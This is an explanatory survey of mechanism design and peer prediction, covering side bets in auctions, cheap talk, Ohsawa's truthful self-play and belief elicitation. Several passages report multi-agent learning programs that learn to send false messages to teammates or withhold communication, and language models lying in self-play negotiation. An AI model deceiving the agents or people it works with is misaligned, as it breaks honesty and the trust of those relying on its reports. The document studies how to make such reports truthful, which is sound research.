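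When the seller can bet on more than two outcomes, it also matters how the bet divides rewards and punishments among them. *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design under limited liability* (Danau and Vinella, 2016) discusses a contract that rewards a person for one outcome and punishes her equally for all the others. Spreading the punishment evenly helps to keep her largest loss small.

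The seller may not lose much by giving up on side bets. Myerson proves that, in this example, a seller who can never pay the bidders earns at most $66.67, only $3.33 less than the auction with side bets earns. The seller can earn this $66.67 by offering the object at a fixed price of $100, which sells it whenever at least one bidder values it that highly. Nobody loses money, and once the seller has chosen the price, he does not need to know anything about the correlation.

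An honest bidder breaks even on average, but if she dislikes risk, the seller has to pay her to take part. If her dislike of risk is mild, this payment is roughly proportional to the average square of her win or loss. When e falls from 0.25 to 0.01, K becomes 25 times as large and the payment becomes more than 800 times as large.

When a second-price auction is combined with a lottery, risk can keep a bidder from taking part, but it does not give her a reason to lie, because her bid cannot change the lottery whatever the other bidder does. In Myerson's auction, the bets depend on her own report, so risk can affect both whether she takes part and whether she reports truthfully.

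### A seller who does not know the beliefs

The seller must also know how strongly the valuations are correlated. Suppose he designs the bet in Myerson's example for a match probability of 2/3 when it is actually 0.6. An honest bidder who values the object at $10 loses $3 on average, so she would stay away. A bidder who values it at $100 gains $18 by claiming $10 and loses only $12 on the bet, so she would lie. Albert and colleagues report that in an earlier study, even slight uncertainty about beliefs could make the best auction no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price.

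The bidders must not learn too much either. If a bidder who values the object at $100 discovers that the other will report $10, she can report $10 as well and expect a profit of $60. Bidders could also collude, like the plumber's customers, by agreeing to both report $10.

Past data can help a seller who does not know the distribution of valuations. *Optimal Auctions for Correlated Buyers with Sampling* (2014) studies a seller who has a finite list of possible distributions and can observe samples from the true one. If he makes the bets depend on the samples as well as the bids, he can take the full surplus under every distribution on the list, without having to guess which one is correct. The true distribution must be on the list, and the bidders must know which one it is.

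If the seller knows nothing about the correlation, his best choice may be to drop the bets. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) cites proofs by Zhang and by He and Li that the ordinary second-price auction is close to optimal in the worst case when there are many bidders.

### How typical the condition is

In the standard model, where the number of possible valuations is fixed and everyone knows the probabilities, a randomly chosen set of probabilities almost always satisfies the condition on beliefs. McAfee and Reny showed that even with infinitely many types, a similar condition lets the seller make each bidder's profit arbitrarily small, though perhaps not zero. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2019) gives new proofs of their theorem.

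Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this impression comes from fixing the number of types in advance. Suppose Ann believes there is a 60% chance that Ben's valuation is high, whether she values the piano at $50 or $80. Any bet on Ben's report is worth the same to her in both cases, so the seller cannot use bets to learn which valuation she has. A larger model can combine this situation with another in which the condition holds, giving the first a probability of only 1%. The combined model still contains both versions of Ann, so full extraction fails there too. If the set of possible models includes all such combinations, failure is typical.

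Nishimura reports that Chen and Xiong reached the opposite conclusion in 2013 using a different definition of "typical". The dispute may matter less to a seller than it seems, because even if the condition holds, a very weak correlation would require bets that nobody could afford.

### An experiment with side bets

Nishimura tested the bets on 150 people, nearly all students at Kansai University in Japan. They bid in pairs for 40 rounds and could not refuse to take part. Each player's valuation was 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 points. The two valuations matched 40% of the time, and everyone knew the probabilities. As in the plumber lottery, points determined a player's chance of winning a larger reward.

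Some pairs played a second-price auction with a lottery that depended only on the other player's bid. The lottery gave a player 18 points if the other bid 0 and took 42 points from her if the other bid 40. Honesty was a dominant strategy. The other pairs played a first-price auction, in which the winner pays her own bid, with bets designed to make honesty the only equilibrium.

In both auctions, players often bid more than their valuations. The seller earned 83% more than predicted in the second-price auction and 24% more in the first-price auction, and the players lost points on average. Overbidding declined slightly over time in the first-price auction but persisted in the second-price auction. Many players would probably have left if they had been free to.

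Spite is one possible explanation. In the second-price auction, a player who raised her bid from 30 to 40 made her opponent lose another 24 points through the lottery. But people also overbid in ordinary second-price auctions, and Nishimura did not run one for comparison, so the experiment does not show how much of the overbidding the lottery caused.

Bets may work better when other players cannot influence them. Nishimura describes experiments by Krajbich and colleagues on paying for public projects. A player's lottery depended on a noisy measurement of her own valuation, which came from a brain scanner in one study and a computer simulation in another. These lotteries performed surprisingly well.

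### Making honesty the only equilibrium

The side bets in Myerson's auction make honesty an equilibrium but leave a bad equilibrium in place. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, instead uses side payments to eliminate every equilibrium except the honest one. He starts with rules under which every player already strictly prefers honesty if the others are honest. His proof covers players whose private information is independent (the case e = 0), where Cremer and McLean's bets are useless.

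Suppose two bidders are each equally likely to have a high or a low valuation. When their reports match, the first receives K/4 and the second pays K²/4. When their reports differ, the first pays K/4 and the second receives K²/4. If the second bidder is honest, she reports "high" half the time, so the first bidder's payments average zero whatever the first bidder reports. The same is true with the roles reversed. The payments therefore do not change either bidder's incentive to be honest when the other is honest.

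The payments matter when someone lies. Suppose the first bidder always says "low" and the second always says "high". The first pays K/4 every time, and could receive K/4 by switching to "high". If K is large enough, this gain of K/2 outweighs anything else she could lose by switching. But if both say "high", the second bidder wants to switch to "low". As K grows, the only stable arrangement is one where each report occurs about as often as it would if everyone were honest.

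A bidder could still try to produce the right frequencies by ignoring her valuation and tossing a coin, but the rules of the original auction make honesty strictly better if her opponent's reports have the right frequencies. Because the valuations are independent, the auction is then almost the same for her as it would be against an honest opponent.

Whitmeyer extends this argument to any finite number of players and reports by pairing reports from different players. Some of one player's reports may be left unpaired, so the payments alone may not determine how often she uses each of them. Her payments grow in proportion to K and everyone else's in proportion to K², and Whitmeyer uses this difference to show that she must be honest too. He proves that beyond some finite K, honesty is the only equilibrium.

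Whitmeyer does not give a formula for that K. It differs from the K in the basic inequality because it does not have to outweigh what a player could gain by lying when the others are honest. The original rules must already make such lying unprofitable. This is why the theorem is compatible with Waggoner and Chen's proof that peer prediction can't remove every uninformative equilibrium. Whitmeyer assumes that players with different private information value the possible outcomes differently, whereas the preferences of the plumber's customers do not depend on what they saw.

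He also shows that a designer who can set payments of any size can write rules whose only equilibrium is honest and whose result is as close as she likes to that of any equilibrium players would willingly join. Players need only expect to do well enough on average, so some may have to risk large losses. Limited wealth and dislike of risk are therefore obstacles here too.

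## Two agents who share one bit before acting

Bidders in an auction report to a seller who has promised to follow a fixed rule. In other games, players report to each other, and each decides whether to believe what she hears. *Unbiased Self-Play* (Ohsawa, 2021), published in 2023 as *Truthful Self-Play*, analyzes a very small game of this kind and applies the result to computer programs that learn to work together.

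In this game, a coin lies under a cup. Mia and Noah each independently get to peek at it with probability λ. They then say "heads" or "tails" at the same time, and each writes down a guess. A player who has not peeked picks a message at random. If both guesses are right, each player gets c. If only one is right, that player gets 1 and the other loses 1. If both are wrong, neither gets anything.

### Why an informed player lies

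Suppose Mia has peeked, Noah has not, and he believes whatever she says. If she tells the truth, both guess correctly and she gets c. If she lies, only she guesses correctly and she gets 1. She therefore prefers to lie whenever c is below 1, even though this lowers the pair's total from 2c to 0. If Noah has peeked too, he writes down what he saw and her message makes no difference. Her average outside gain from lying is therefore

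g = (1 − c)(1 − λ).

The designer cannot see the coin, but she can compare Mia's message with Noah's guess and fine Mia K if they differ. This is peer prediction with an action in place of the second report. Noah's guess contradicts a lie only if he has peeked, which happens with probability λ. It never contradicts the truth, because he has either seen the same thing or believes her. Mia prefers honesty if

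λK > (1 − c)(1 − λ), or K > (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ.

Mia cannot fool a player who has seen the coin, so this is the version of the basic inequality in which a liar loses her gain when something contradicts her. The numbers below are for c = 0.5.

| Chance that each player peeks (λ) | Average gain from lying | K must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.125 |

A smaller K is enough to enforce honesty when the players are better informed, because Noah is then more likely to expose a lie and less likely to believe it. When λ rises from 0.2 to 0.8, exposure becomes four times as likely and the average gain from lying falls to a quarter, so the required K falls by a factor of 16.

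The fine works only if Mia does not know whether Noah has peeked. If she knew that he had not, she could lie without risk, however large K was. If the rules let exactly one of them peek each time, then whenever Mia peeked, she would know that Noah had not.

### A player who stops believing

Ohsawa concludes that without the fine, informed players always lie and uninformed players always believe them. But if Noah knows that Mia lies whenever she has peeked, he can write down the opposite of what she says. Her lies would then help him as much as the truth would, and she would have a reason to start telling the truth to fool him again.

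This cycle stops only when Noah's guess no longer depends on Mia's message. Suppose he guesses heads more often after hearing "heads" than after hearing "tails". An informed Mia then says "heads" only when she has seen tails, so hearing "heads" is evidence of tails and Noah is responding the wrong way. The same reasoning rules out a strategy in which Noah tends to guess the opposite of what she says. As long as players who know nothing guess independently of each other, every equilibrium without a fine is uninformative.

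Economists call free, unverifiable messages like Mia's "cheap talk". Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that any equilibrium of a game without messages remains an equilibrium when players can talk, because they can ignore what they hear. Sometimes, though, messages can convey information. In a model by Crawford and Sobel, a sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver's answer to be slightly too high. If she wants it to be 0.05 too high, she can credibly reveal which of up to three ranges contains the number. If she wants it to be 0.25 too high, she can't credibly reveal anything. The coin game doesn't allow even partial disclosure, because an informed Mia always wants an uninformed Noah to be wrong.

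The table shows how much the two players earn together when c and λ are both 0.5.

| Who has peeked | Probability | Honest messages | Ignored messages | Believed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.8125 | 0.5625 | 0.3125 |

Ohsawa finds that honesty has a benefit of 0.5 over lies that are believed. The benefit of honesty over messages that are ignored is 0.25. The second benefit is half the first for any c below 1 and any λ.

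In a truthful equilibrium, Noah believes Mia because she is honest, so the calculation of what she could gain by lying is correct, and the threshold for K holds without assuming that he is gullible.

The fine can also get the players out of the uninformative equilibrium, which the payments to the plumber's customers could not do alone. Suppose Noah ignores Mia's messages and guesses at random when he has not peeked. With λ = 0.5, his guess contradicts her message with probability 0.25 if she tells the truth and 0.75 if she lies. Any fine therefore gives her a reason to be honest, which gives him a reason to listen. The fine works because Noah wants to guess correctly, so his guess matches the coin whenever he has seen it.

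An exception arises when uninformed players always guess heads and λ is below 0.5. If λ is 0.2 and Mia sees tails, Noah's guess contradicts "tails" with probability 0.8 and "heads" with probability 0.2. So she does better to say "heads" whatever she has seen, and a larger fine only strengthens her reason to do so.

### Do programs that learn believe lies?

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) tested both kinds of receiver in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually makes the rewarded ones more likely. They first trained a team of programs to share information while exploring a grid or finding paths through it. They then replaced one member with a selfish program and trained only that program.

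The selfish program learned to send false messages and earned 112% to 229% more than a selfish program that could not communicate. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the rest of the team learn again, the advantage disappeared. In one exploration task, the selfish program's average score fell from 104 to 33, below the 46 it earned without communication, while the rest of the team recovered from 46 to 61. The scores varied a lot between episodes, especially in the path-finding task, but the pattern was the same in all three tasks. Lying helped the selfish program only while the receivers could not adapt, which is what Ohsawa's argument assumes. Blumenkamp and Prorok left the case where both sides learn together to future work.

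Lin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained both sides together. In their game, a professor recommends students to an employer, and a third of the students are strong. The professor gains 1 for every student hired. The employer gains 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. With a standard learning method, the programs ended in the uninformative equilibrium, the worst outcome for both. When Lin and colleagues required the professor's letters to be worth following, the employer learned to use them, and the professor got his best outcome. They repeated each experiment at least 15 times. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) similarly found that cheap talk helped programs negotiate when each was also rewarded for the other's gains, but not when each was rewarded only for its own.

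### Who receives the fine

An honest player can still be fined. If Mia has not peeked, she has to pick a message at random, and an informed Noah contradicts it half the time. If λ is 0.2 and K is 2, these fines average 0.32 per game for the two players together. Honesty raises the players' combined payoff from 0.36 to 0.52 before fines. If the designer kept the fines, the players would be left with 0.20 and would be better off ignoring each other.

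Ohsawa avoids this loss by making the side payoffs sum to zero. When Noah's guess contradicts Mia's message, she pays him K, and when her guess contradicts his message, he pays her K. With more players, each pays K times the number of guesses that contradict her message, minus the average of this amount over all players. The payments cancel out, so the designer needs no money and the group cannot increase its total by manipulating the side payoffs, the way the plumber's customers could.

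But Noah now earns K by contradicting Mia, which gives him a reason to write down a guess he thinks is wrong. Suppose he has not peeked. If he always writes the opposite of what she says, he collects K every time. With probability λ, she has peeked, and his wrong guess turns a gain of c into a loss of 1. If she has not peeked, her message is random and defying it costs him nothing on average. Defying her therefore pays if

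K > λ(1 + c).

With c = 0.5 and λ = 0.8, this limit is 1.2, well above the 0.125 that K must exceed for honest messages. When λ is 0.5, the limit is 0.75 and K must exceed 0.5. When λ is 0.2, the limit is 0.3 but K must exceed 2, so no K works. The two conditions conflict whenever λ is below about 0.43. Ohsawa's proof does not account for this conflict because it changes the players' messages while holding their guesses fixed. "Players who report and then act" covers players who can change both.

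Miller and colleagues show how to avoid a similar problem when at least three people rate a product. Each rater's score depends on how her rating compares with a second rater's, and a third rater pays her that score. The payments sum to zero because the raters pay one another, and they don't distort anyone's incentives because no rater pays a score that her own rating can affect.

This solution only partly carries over to the coin game. Suppose Lena joins, and Mia pays Noah whenever Lena's guess contradicts Mia's message. Noah does not make that guess, but he also talks to Lena before she guesses, so he may gain by misleading her. Miller and colleagues rule this out by collecting all the ratings before revealing any.

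Ohsawa's threshold assumes that each player must say "heads" or "tails". If Mia could avoid the fine by staying silent, she would. With c and λ at 0.5, an informed Mia averages 0.5 if she is honest and 0.625 if she stays silent, because an uninformed Noah then guesses wrong half the time. Raising K does not help, because a silent Mia never pays it. The designer could reward messages that Noah's guess confirms, but this would also reward players who have seen nothing for pretending to know.

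Programs learn to use silence this way. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, a network in which each agent can either send its internal state to the others or send nothing. In one task, predators search a grid for a stationary prey. When the predators competed for the reward, they rarely communicated, and they stopped communicating once they had reached the prey. When Singh and colleagues trained the prey as well, it learned to stay silent in every version of the task.

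### A theorem about programs that learn

Ohsawa generalizes the coin game to a training method called truthful self-play. In ordinary self-play, copies of the same program learn by playing with each other. Truthful self-play adds the side payoffs to their rewards.

At each step, every agent observes part of its surroundings, updates its memory and sends a message to the others. It then reads their messages and acts. The method scores each message by how well it predicts each of the other agents' actions. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the shared program would give that action if it saw only the message. The method subtracts the average score so that the side payoffs sum to zero, then multiplies the result by K. Finally, it adjusts the program with a policy gradient, an estimate of which small changes would increase the total reward. Ohsawa calls the side payoffs "imaginary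 rewards" and records them as imaginary numbers to keep them separate from the real ones.

According to the theorem, truthful self-play converges to the global optimum, the best possible joint behaviour, if K is finite and large enough. K must exceed the largest ratio, over all ways of sending messages, of the effect of changing the messages on the real rewards to the effect on the side payoffs. In the coin game, this ratio is (1 − c)(1 − λ)/λ. If some false message raises the real rewards without lowering the side payoffs, no finite K is large enough.

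The proof treats the other agents' actions as if they depended on the same information that the sender had, which limits what the theorem can establish. This is reasonable when Mia and Noah guess the same coin, but two cars arriving at a junction from different roads may need to act differently even if both know everything.

The proof also relies on the policy gradient reaching the global optimum. In general, small improvements can lead to a local optimum, where no small change helps but a large one would. Blumenkamp and Prorok prove only that their training method, which also uses policy gradients, reaches a local optimum. "Agents who learn by changing one thing at a time" explains why learning can stall this way.

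The side payoffs depend on the agents' messages, which is how they are supposed to encourage honesty. Ohsawa also treats them as a baseline, an amount subtracted from rewards to make learning less noisy, and argues that they qualify because they average zero. But a baseline must not depend on what the agent chooses, which is why it does not change the average direction of learning. If the side payoffs were a baseline, they would have no effect on what the agents learn.

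Ohsawa withdrew the paper in May 2022, citing "several mathematical flaws", and began posting new versions in October. The conference version still contains the steps described here. The calculation of Mia's gain from lying does not depend on those steps, but the general theorem is not a reliable guarantee.

Even in the coin game, players can do better than the outcome that Ohsawa calls the global optimum. With c and λ at 0.5, that outcome gives them a total of 0.8125. The total would rise to 0.875 if players who have seen nothing always said "heads" instead of choosing at random, because two uninformed players would then make the same guess and both be right half the time instead of a quarter.

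*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves the narrower result that agents learn to report honestly under one peer prediction rule if their learning methods meet certain conditions.

### Predators, cars and StarCraft

Ohsawa tested truthful self-play on three kinds of task. In the first, three or five predators search a grid for a prey. Each loses 0.05 per step until it reaches the prey, and those that have reached it share the reward, so they have a reason to send the others in the wrong direction. In the second, 5 to 20 cars with limited sight cross a road junction. They lose 0.05 per step and 1 for each collision. In the third, ten units in the video game StarCraft either search for an enemy or fight three enemies.

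The table compares IC3Net trained by ordinary self-play with IC3Net trained by truthful self-play. Each entry is the average loss ± one standard deviation over three repetitions, and a lower loss is better.

| Task | Ordinary self-play | Truthful self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 3 predators | 1.03 ± 0.06 | 0.69 ± 0.14 |
| 5 predators | 2.44 ± 0.18 | 2.34 ± 0.21 |
| 5 cars | 4.35 ± 0.72 | 3.93 ± 1.46 |
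| 10 cars | 17.54 ± 6.44 | 12.83 ± 2.50 |
| 20 cars | 216.31 ± 131.7 | 132.60 ± 17.91 |
| StarCraft search | 2.28 ± 1.43 | 1.36 ± 0.11 |
| StarCraft combat | 3.82 ± 0.39 | 1.72 ± 1.55 |

Truthful self-play had the lower average loss in all seven tasks, which would be unlikely if it made no difference. But three repetitions are too few to estimate the size of the improvement in any one task well. The difference is larger than the sum of the two standard deviations in only two tasks, the one with three predators and StarCraft combat. In both StarCraft tasks, an older network called CommNet also did better than IC3Net under ordinary self-play. Truthful self-play had a lower average loss than CommNet by 0.23 in the search and 1.49 in combat.

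The theorem does not give a usable value of K for tasks this complicated, because nobody can check every possible way of sending messages. Ohsawa instead tried 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 and reported results for the best value, 10. Ohsawa tuned no other settings, so truthful self-play had some tuning that ordinary self-play did not, which may have exaggerated its advantage.

The results also do not show how much of the improvement came from honesty. Ohsawa reports that the side payoffs led agents to share their true internal states in the task with three predators, but other additions to the reward can also help agents learn. Ohsawa describes a comparison with a curiosity bonus, which could have helped to separate the two explanations, but does not include it in the tables of results.

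### What has followed

Ohsawa described these results as state of the art, but compared them with networks from 2018 and earlier. Researchers still use the predator and traffic tasks. *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026) includes IC3Net alongside newer methods such as CommFormer. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) found that CommNet and another established method, TarMAC, did well in some tasks and failed completely in others. A method that beats one of them on a few tasks may therefore not beat it on others.

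Other researchers have looked for better ways to set the payments than trying a few values of K. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) studies a designer who starts out knowing nothing about the agents' beliefs. She estimates those beliefs over many rounds and lowers the payments as her estimates improve, leaving enough margin for error that the agents very probably stay honest throughout. The total cost of her initial ignorance grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so its average per round shrinks towards zero. Han and colleagues prove that no such method can do better in the long run.

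*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction scores to reward language models for truthful answers during training. It also proves a theorem that allows participants to start with different beliefs, within limits.

Side payoffs may not always be necessary for truthful reports. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) trained language models to negotiate by playing with copies of themselves, with no penalty for lying. In games where their interests partly conflicted, the share of messages that were false or inconsistent fell from 27% to 6%. These messages include impossible offers and contradictions as well as lies about an item's value to the model, so much of the drop may come from fewer mistakes rather than more honesty.

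## Players who report and then act

In Ohsawa's proof, players could change their messages but not their guesses. A player who can change both has more ways to cheat, and some changes help the player only when made together. Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, showed how a designer can account for all these ways to cheat.

In this setting, each player confidentially reports her private information to a mediator, who then confidentially recommends an action to her. The mediator cannot verify the reports, and nobody has to follow his advice. A player is honest if she reports the truth and obedient if she does what he recommends. The mediator's plan is incentive compatible if being honest and obedient is each player's best choice when the others are honest and obedient. The revelation principle still holds, because for any other plan,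 the mediator can work out how each player would have lied and disobeyed, and recommend the action she would have ended up taking.

In economics, adverse selection is the problem of getting honest reports, and moral hazard is the problem of getting people to take the right hidden actions. Gan, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Coordination in Generalized Principal-Agent Problems*, note that most later research has dealt with only one of the two.

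### Obedience on its own

Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* gives an example in which nobody has private information, so only obedience matters. Two players can each push or yield. If both yield, each gets 4. If only one pushes, she gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both push, both get 0. They would like to settle on 4 each, but a player who expects the other to yield would rather push.

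In one equilibrium, each player pushes at random half the time and averages 2.5. If they toss a coin to decide who pushes, each averages 3. A mediator can raise this to 3.33 by picking one of the three outcomes where at least one player yields, with equal probability, and telling each player only her own part. A player who hears "push" knows that the other will yield, so she gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to push or yield. She averages 2.5 whether she obeys or not, so she has no reason to disobey.

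The plan relies on secrecy. A player who overheard that both of them were to yield would push instead.

### A lie that pays only with disobedience

Now suppose the player also has private information. Rosa's field has either sandy soil (state A) or clay (state B), and only she knows which. An agency asks her for the soil type, then recommends barley if she reports sand and rice if she reports clay. The crop that suits her soil is worth 10 to her, and the other is worth 4. The agency also pays a subsidy of 2 to anyone who reports clay, and it does not see what she plants.

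Rosa's soil is sandy, so her payoffs are as follows.

| Report | Plants what the agency recommends | Plants the other crop |
|---|---|---|
| Sand (true) | 10 | 4 |
| Clay (false) | 6 | 12 |

Rosa gains 2 if she reports clay, ignores the advice and plants barley, because she gets the subsidy as well as the right crop. The agency misses this if it checks one deviation at a time, because she loses 6 if she reports honestly but plants rice, and loses 4 if she reports clay and then plants rice as advised.

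The agency can prevent this by testing the soil and paying a reward K for a true report. Reporting truthfully and obeying then earns 10 + K, so K must exceed 2, although no reward seemed necessary from the separate checks. If the agency tests only one field in five, K must exceed 10. The section "Agents who learn by changing one thing at a time" uses these four payoffs again, for players who cannot change their report and action together.

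The basic inequality still works if g is the gain from a lie followed by the best possible action. An agency that assumes Rosa will follow its advice calculates g as −4 instead of 2. This mistake becomes harder to notice as the choice of crop becomes more important. If the wrong crop were worth 0, lying and obeying would leave Rosa 8 worse off, so the separate check would look even more reassuring, but K would still have to exceed 2.

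To state the condition generally, let t be what the player knows and s what she reports. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the mediator recommends action a after report s, p(s) the payment that comes with that report, and u(a, t) the value of the action to her. In a simplified form of the constraint that Gan and colleagues set out, honesty and obedience are best if, for every t and every s,

p(t) + Σₐ π(a | t) u(a, t) ≥ p(s) + Σₐ π(a | s) max_b u(b, t).

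The left side is her payoff from being honest and obedient. The right side is her payoff from reporting s, hearing the recommendation a, and then taking whichever action b is best for her. When s equals t, her report is true, so the inequality covers only disobedience. For Rosa, with t = A and s = B, the left side is 10 and the right side is 2 + 10 = 12, so the condition fails. Without the maximum, the right side would be 2 + 4 = 6, and the plan would seem to give Rosa no reason to lie.

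A designer needs only one inequality for each pair of true and reported types. With ten types and ten actions, that is 100 inequalities, even though a player has 10 billion ways of responding to the ten possible recommendations. If the mediator's options are also finite, finding the best plan is a linear programme, like finding the cheapest payments for the plumber's customers. Gan and colleagues give an efficient method for mediators with infinitely many options, such as payments of any size.

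### Removing the temptation without a test

The agency may not need a truth reward. If it can see the field, it can pay the subsidy only when rice is growing there. Rosa then gets 10 if she reports clay and plants barley, which is no better than being honest. Rasmusen (1999), in *The Revelation Principle and Moral Hazard with Hidden Knowledge*, applies the same remedy to a salesman who tells his manager what kind of customer he faces and then decides how hard to sell. The manager can see the sales but not the customer, so she attaches a wage and a sales target to each report. A false report then commits the salesman to a target that does not suit the customer.

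The agency could also pay 2 for either report. Rasmusen gives a similar example with income tax. If people who earn $70,000 can claim to earn $50,000 and the state can never catch them, it can charge both groups the same tax and collect as much as before, without giving anyone a reason to lie. But they have no reason to tell the truth either. With equal subsidies, Rosa gets 12 from planting barley whether she reports honestly or claims to have clay.

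The temptation to lie also depends on Rosa knowing which crop suits her soil. Suppose there are four crops, and only the agency knows which one suits which soil. If she falsely reports clay, the agency recommends rice. She can infer that rice is wrong for sand, but she has to pick one of the other three crops at random. The crop is then worth 6 on average, and the subsidy brings her total to 8. This is less than the 10 she gets by being honest, so the agency's advice is enough of a reward for her to report truthfully.

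### An able firm that pretends to be ordinary

Rasmusen applies the theory to a government that orders a cruise missile from a firm. The government reimburses the firm's costs and pays it a subsidy. It can see what the missile cost, but not the firm's ability or effort.

For example, suppose an ordinary firm would build the missile for $100 million without any effort, and an able firm for $96 million. Cutting the cost by a further $e million takes effort that the firm dislikes as much as losing $e²/20 million. Each extra million saved is worth more than the effort it takes, up to a saving of $10 million, so the government wants either kind of firm to save that much, which takes $5 million worth of effort. It sets a target of $90 million for an ordinary firm and $86 million for an able one, and pays a subsidy of $5 million to a firm that meets its target.

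An able firm that does the full work breaks even whether it admits its ability or claims to be ordinary. If it admits its ability but saves only $6 million, it misses its target and gets no subsidy. If it claims to be ordinary and saves only $6 million, it meets the easier target and collects $5 million for effort that costs it $1.8 million, a gain of $3.2 million.

The government can remove this temptation by paying an able firm $3.2 million more, or $8.2 million in total. An ordinary firm will not falsely claim the higher subsidy, because it would have to save $14 million to reach the lower target, and that takes $9.8 million worth of effort, which is more than the subsidy.

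The government can reduce the extra payment by asking less of ordinary firms. If it raises their target to $92 million and cuts their subsidy to $3.2 million, an able firm gains only $2.4 million by pretending to be ordinary. But a firm that really is ordinary then stops trying too soon, which wastes $0.2 million.

### A reward that spoils the choice

Rosa and the able firm lie about what they know and then act as they please. A reward for honest reporting can cause the opposite problem, in which a player acts badly to have something easier to report.

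Researchers often ask experiment participants to make a choice and then say how confident they are in it. *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) describes a person who answers a multiple-choice question and then earns money for stating the probability that her answer is right. Suppose she assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 to four options. A right answer earns $1, and the researcher subtracts K times the quadratic penalty for her forecast.

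If she picks her best option and says 0.4, she expects $0.40 from her answer and an average penalty of 0.24K. If she picks an option she knows is wrong and says 0, she earns nothing for the answer but incurs no penalty. When K exceeds 1.67, she does better by giving the wrong answer. Her report is still honest, so checking its honesty would not reveal the problem.

In this case, the researcher can simply use a smaller K. If her answer is right with probability p, she expects

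p − Kp(1 − p).

As long as K is at most 1, this rises with p, so her best choice is the most likely answer. The researcher needs K to be above 0 to reward an honest forecast, but not so large that it gives her a reason to pick a less likely answer. K had an upper limit in Mia and Noah's game for a similar reason.

### Questions a researcher can safely ask

A smaller K does not always help. Pęski and Stewart study which questions a researcher can pay a person to answer truthfully without ever making a worse choice more attractive. The rule must work whatever the person believes, and the researcher can ask for only one number.

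The simplest safe question is how much she expects her choice to earn. Suppose the possible earnings lie between 0 and 1, and she expects m on average. She reports r, and the researcher draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If x is below r, she receives whatever her choice earned, and otherwise she receives x. Her average payment is

mr + (1 − r²)/2.

The expected reward is highest when r equals m, where it is (1 + m²)/2. This maximum rises with m, so the choice that is best in the original task is also best for the forecast. The method is a version of one by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. Researchers usually pay in chances of winning a prize, as in the plumber lottery.

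The same method works if the question adds or subtracts something that her choice cannot affect. One example is regret, which is how far she expects to fall short of the best choice in hindsight. Pęski and Stewart prove that a researcher can safely ask about regret in any task. Asking how likely a choice is to be right is safe only in some tasks.

Suppose she guesses a number from 1 to 4 and wins $1 if she is exactly right. The researcher can safely ask how likely her guess is to be right, as with the multiple-choice question. But if a guess that is off by one wins 50 cents, no payment rule makes this question safe.

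| Number | Probability under the first belief | Probability under the second belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Under either belief, or any mixture of the two, guesses of 1 and 4 are equally good and better than the others. The payment for her report must preserve these ties, or it would lead someone with a very slightly different belief to choose the worse guess.

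If she guesses 1, her true report is 0.45 under both beliefs, so her expected payment at the belief halfway between them is the average of her expected payments at the two ends. If she guesses 4, her true report is 0.45 under the first belief, 0.40 under the second and 0.425 halfway between. For each report to be strictly best where it is true, her expected payment at either end must be lower if she reports 0.425 than if she reports the truth. Her expected payment at the halfway belief is therefore below the average of the two ends. So a rule that preserves the ties at both ends breaks the tie at the halfway belief.

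This argument needs at least four possible states. With only two, the probability a person assigns to one state determines all their beliefs about the states, so a researcher can pay for that probability directly.

### Two questions about the same test

In another example, a student takes a test in two parts and earns a point for each right answer. The researcher wants to know how much she expects her average score to improve from the first part to the second. Asking her seems risky, because she could fail the first part on purpose to increase the improvement.

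Pęski and Stewart find a rule that prevents this. Suppose each part has 20 questions and she predicts that her share of right answers will rise by r in the second part. She then receives 1 − r/20 points for each right answer in the first part and 1 + r/20 for each one in the second, minus r²/2 overall. If she predicts a rise of 10 percentage points (r = 0.1), each right answer earns 0.995 points in the first part and 1.005 in the second. Every right answer earns points, so she has no reason to get a question wrong on purpose. Her average total is highest when r is the improvement she really expects.

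By contrast, no rule works when she is asked how likely she is to score at least 50%. A single answer affects whether she reaches this cutoff only if her other answers leave her one point short. Two answers to a question may be equally likely to be right overall, but one may be more likely to be right when she is one point short. Both then give her the same expected score, but that one gives her a better chance of reaching the cutoff, so a payment that depends on that chance can distort her choice.

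A researcher could instead ask for the student's complete beliefs and decide at random whether to pay her for those beliefs or for the test, but with 40 questions the list of probabilities would be impossibly long. The researcher could also keep the question secret until the test is over. This is unlikely to work in an experiment with several rounds, and Pęski and Stewart regard the secrecy as a form of deception if the design depends on it.

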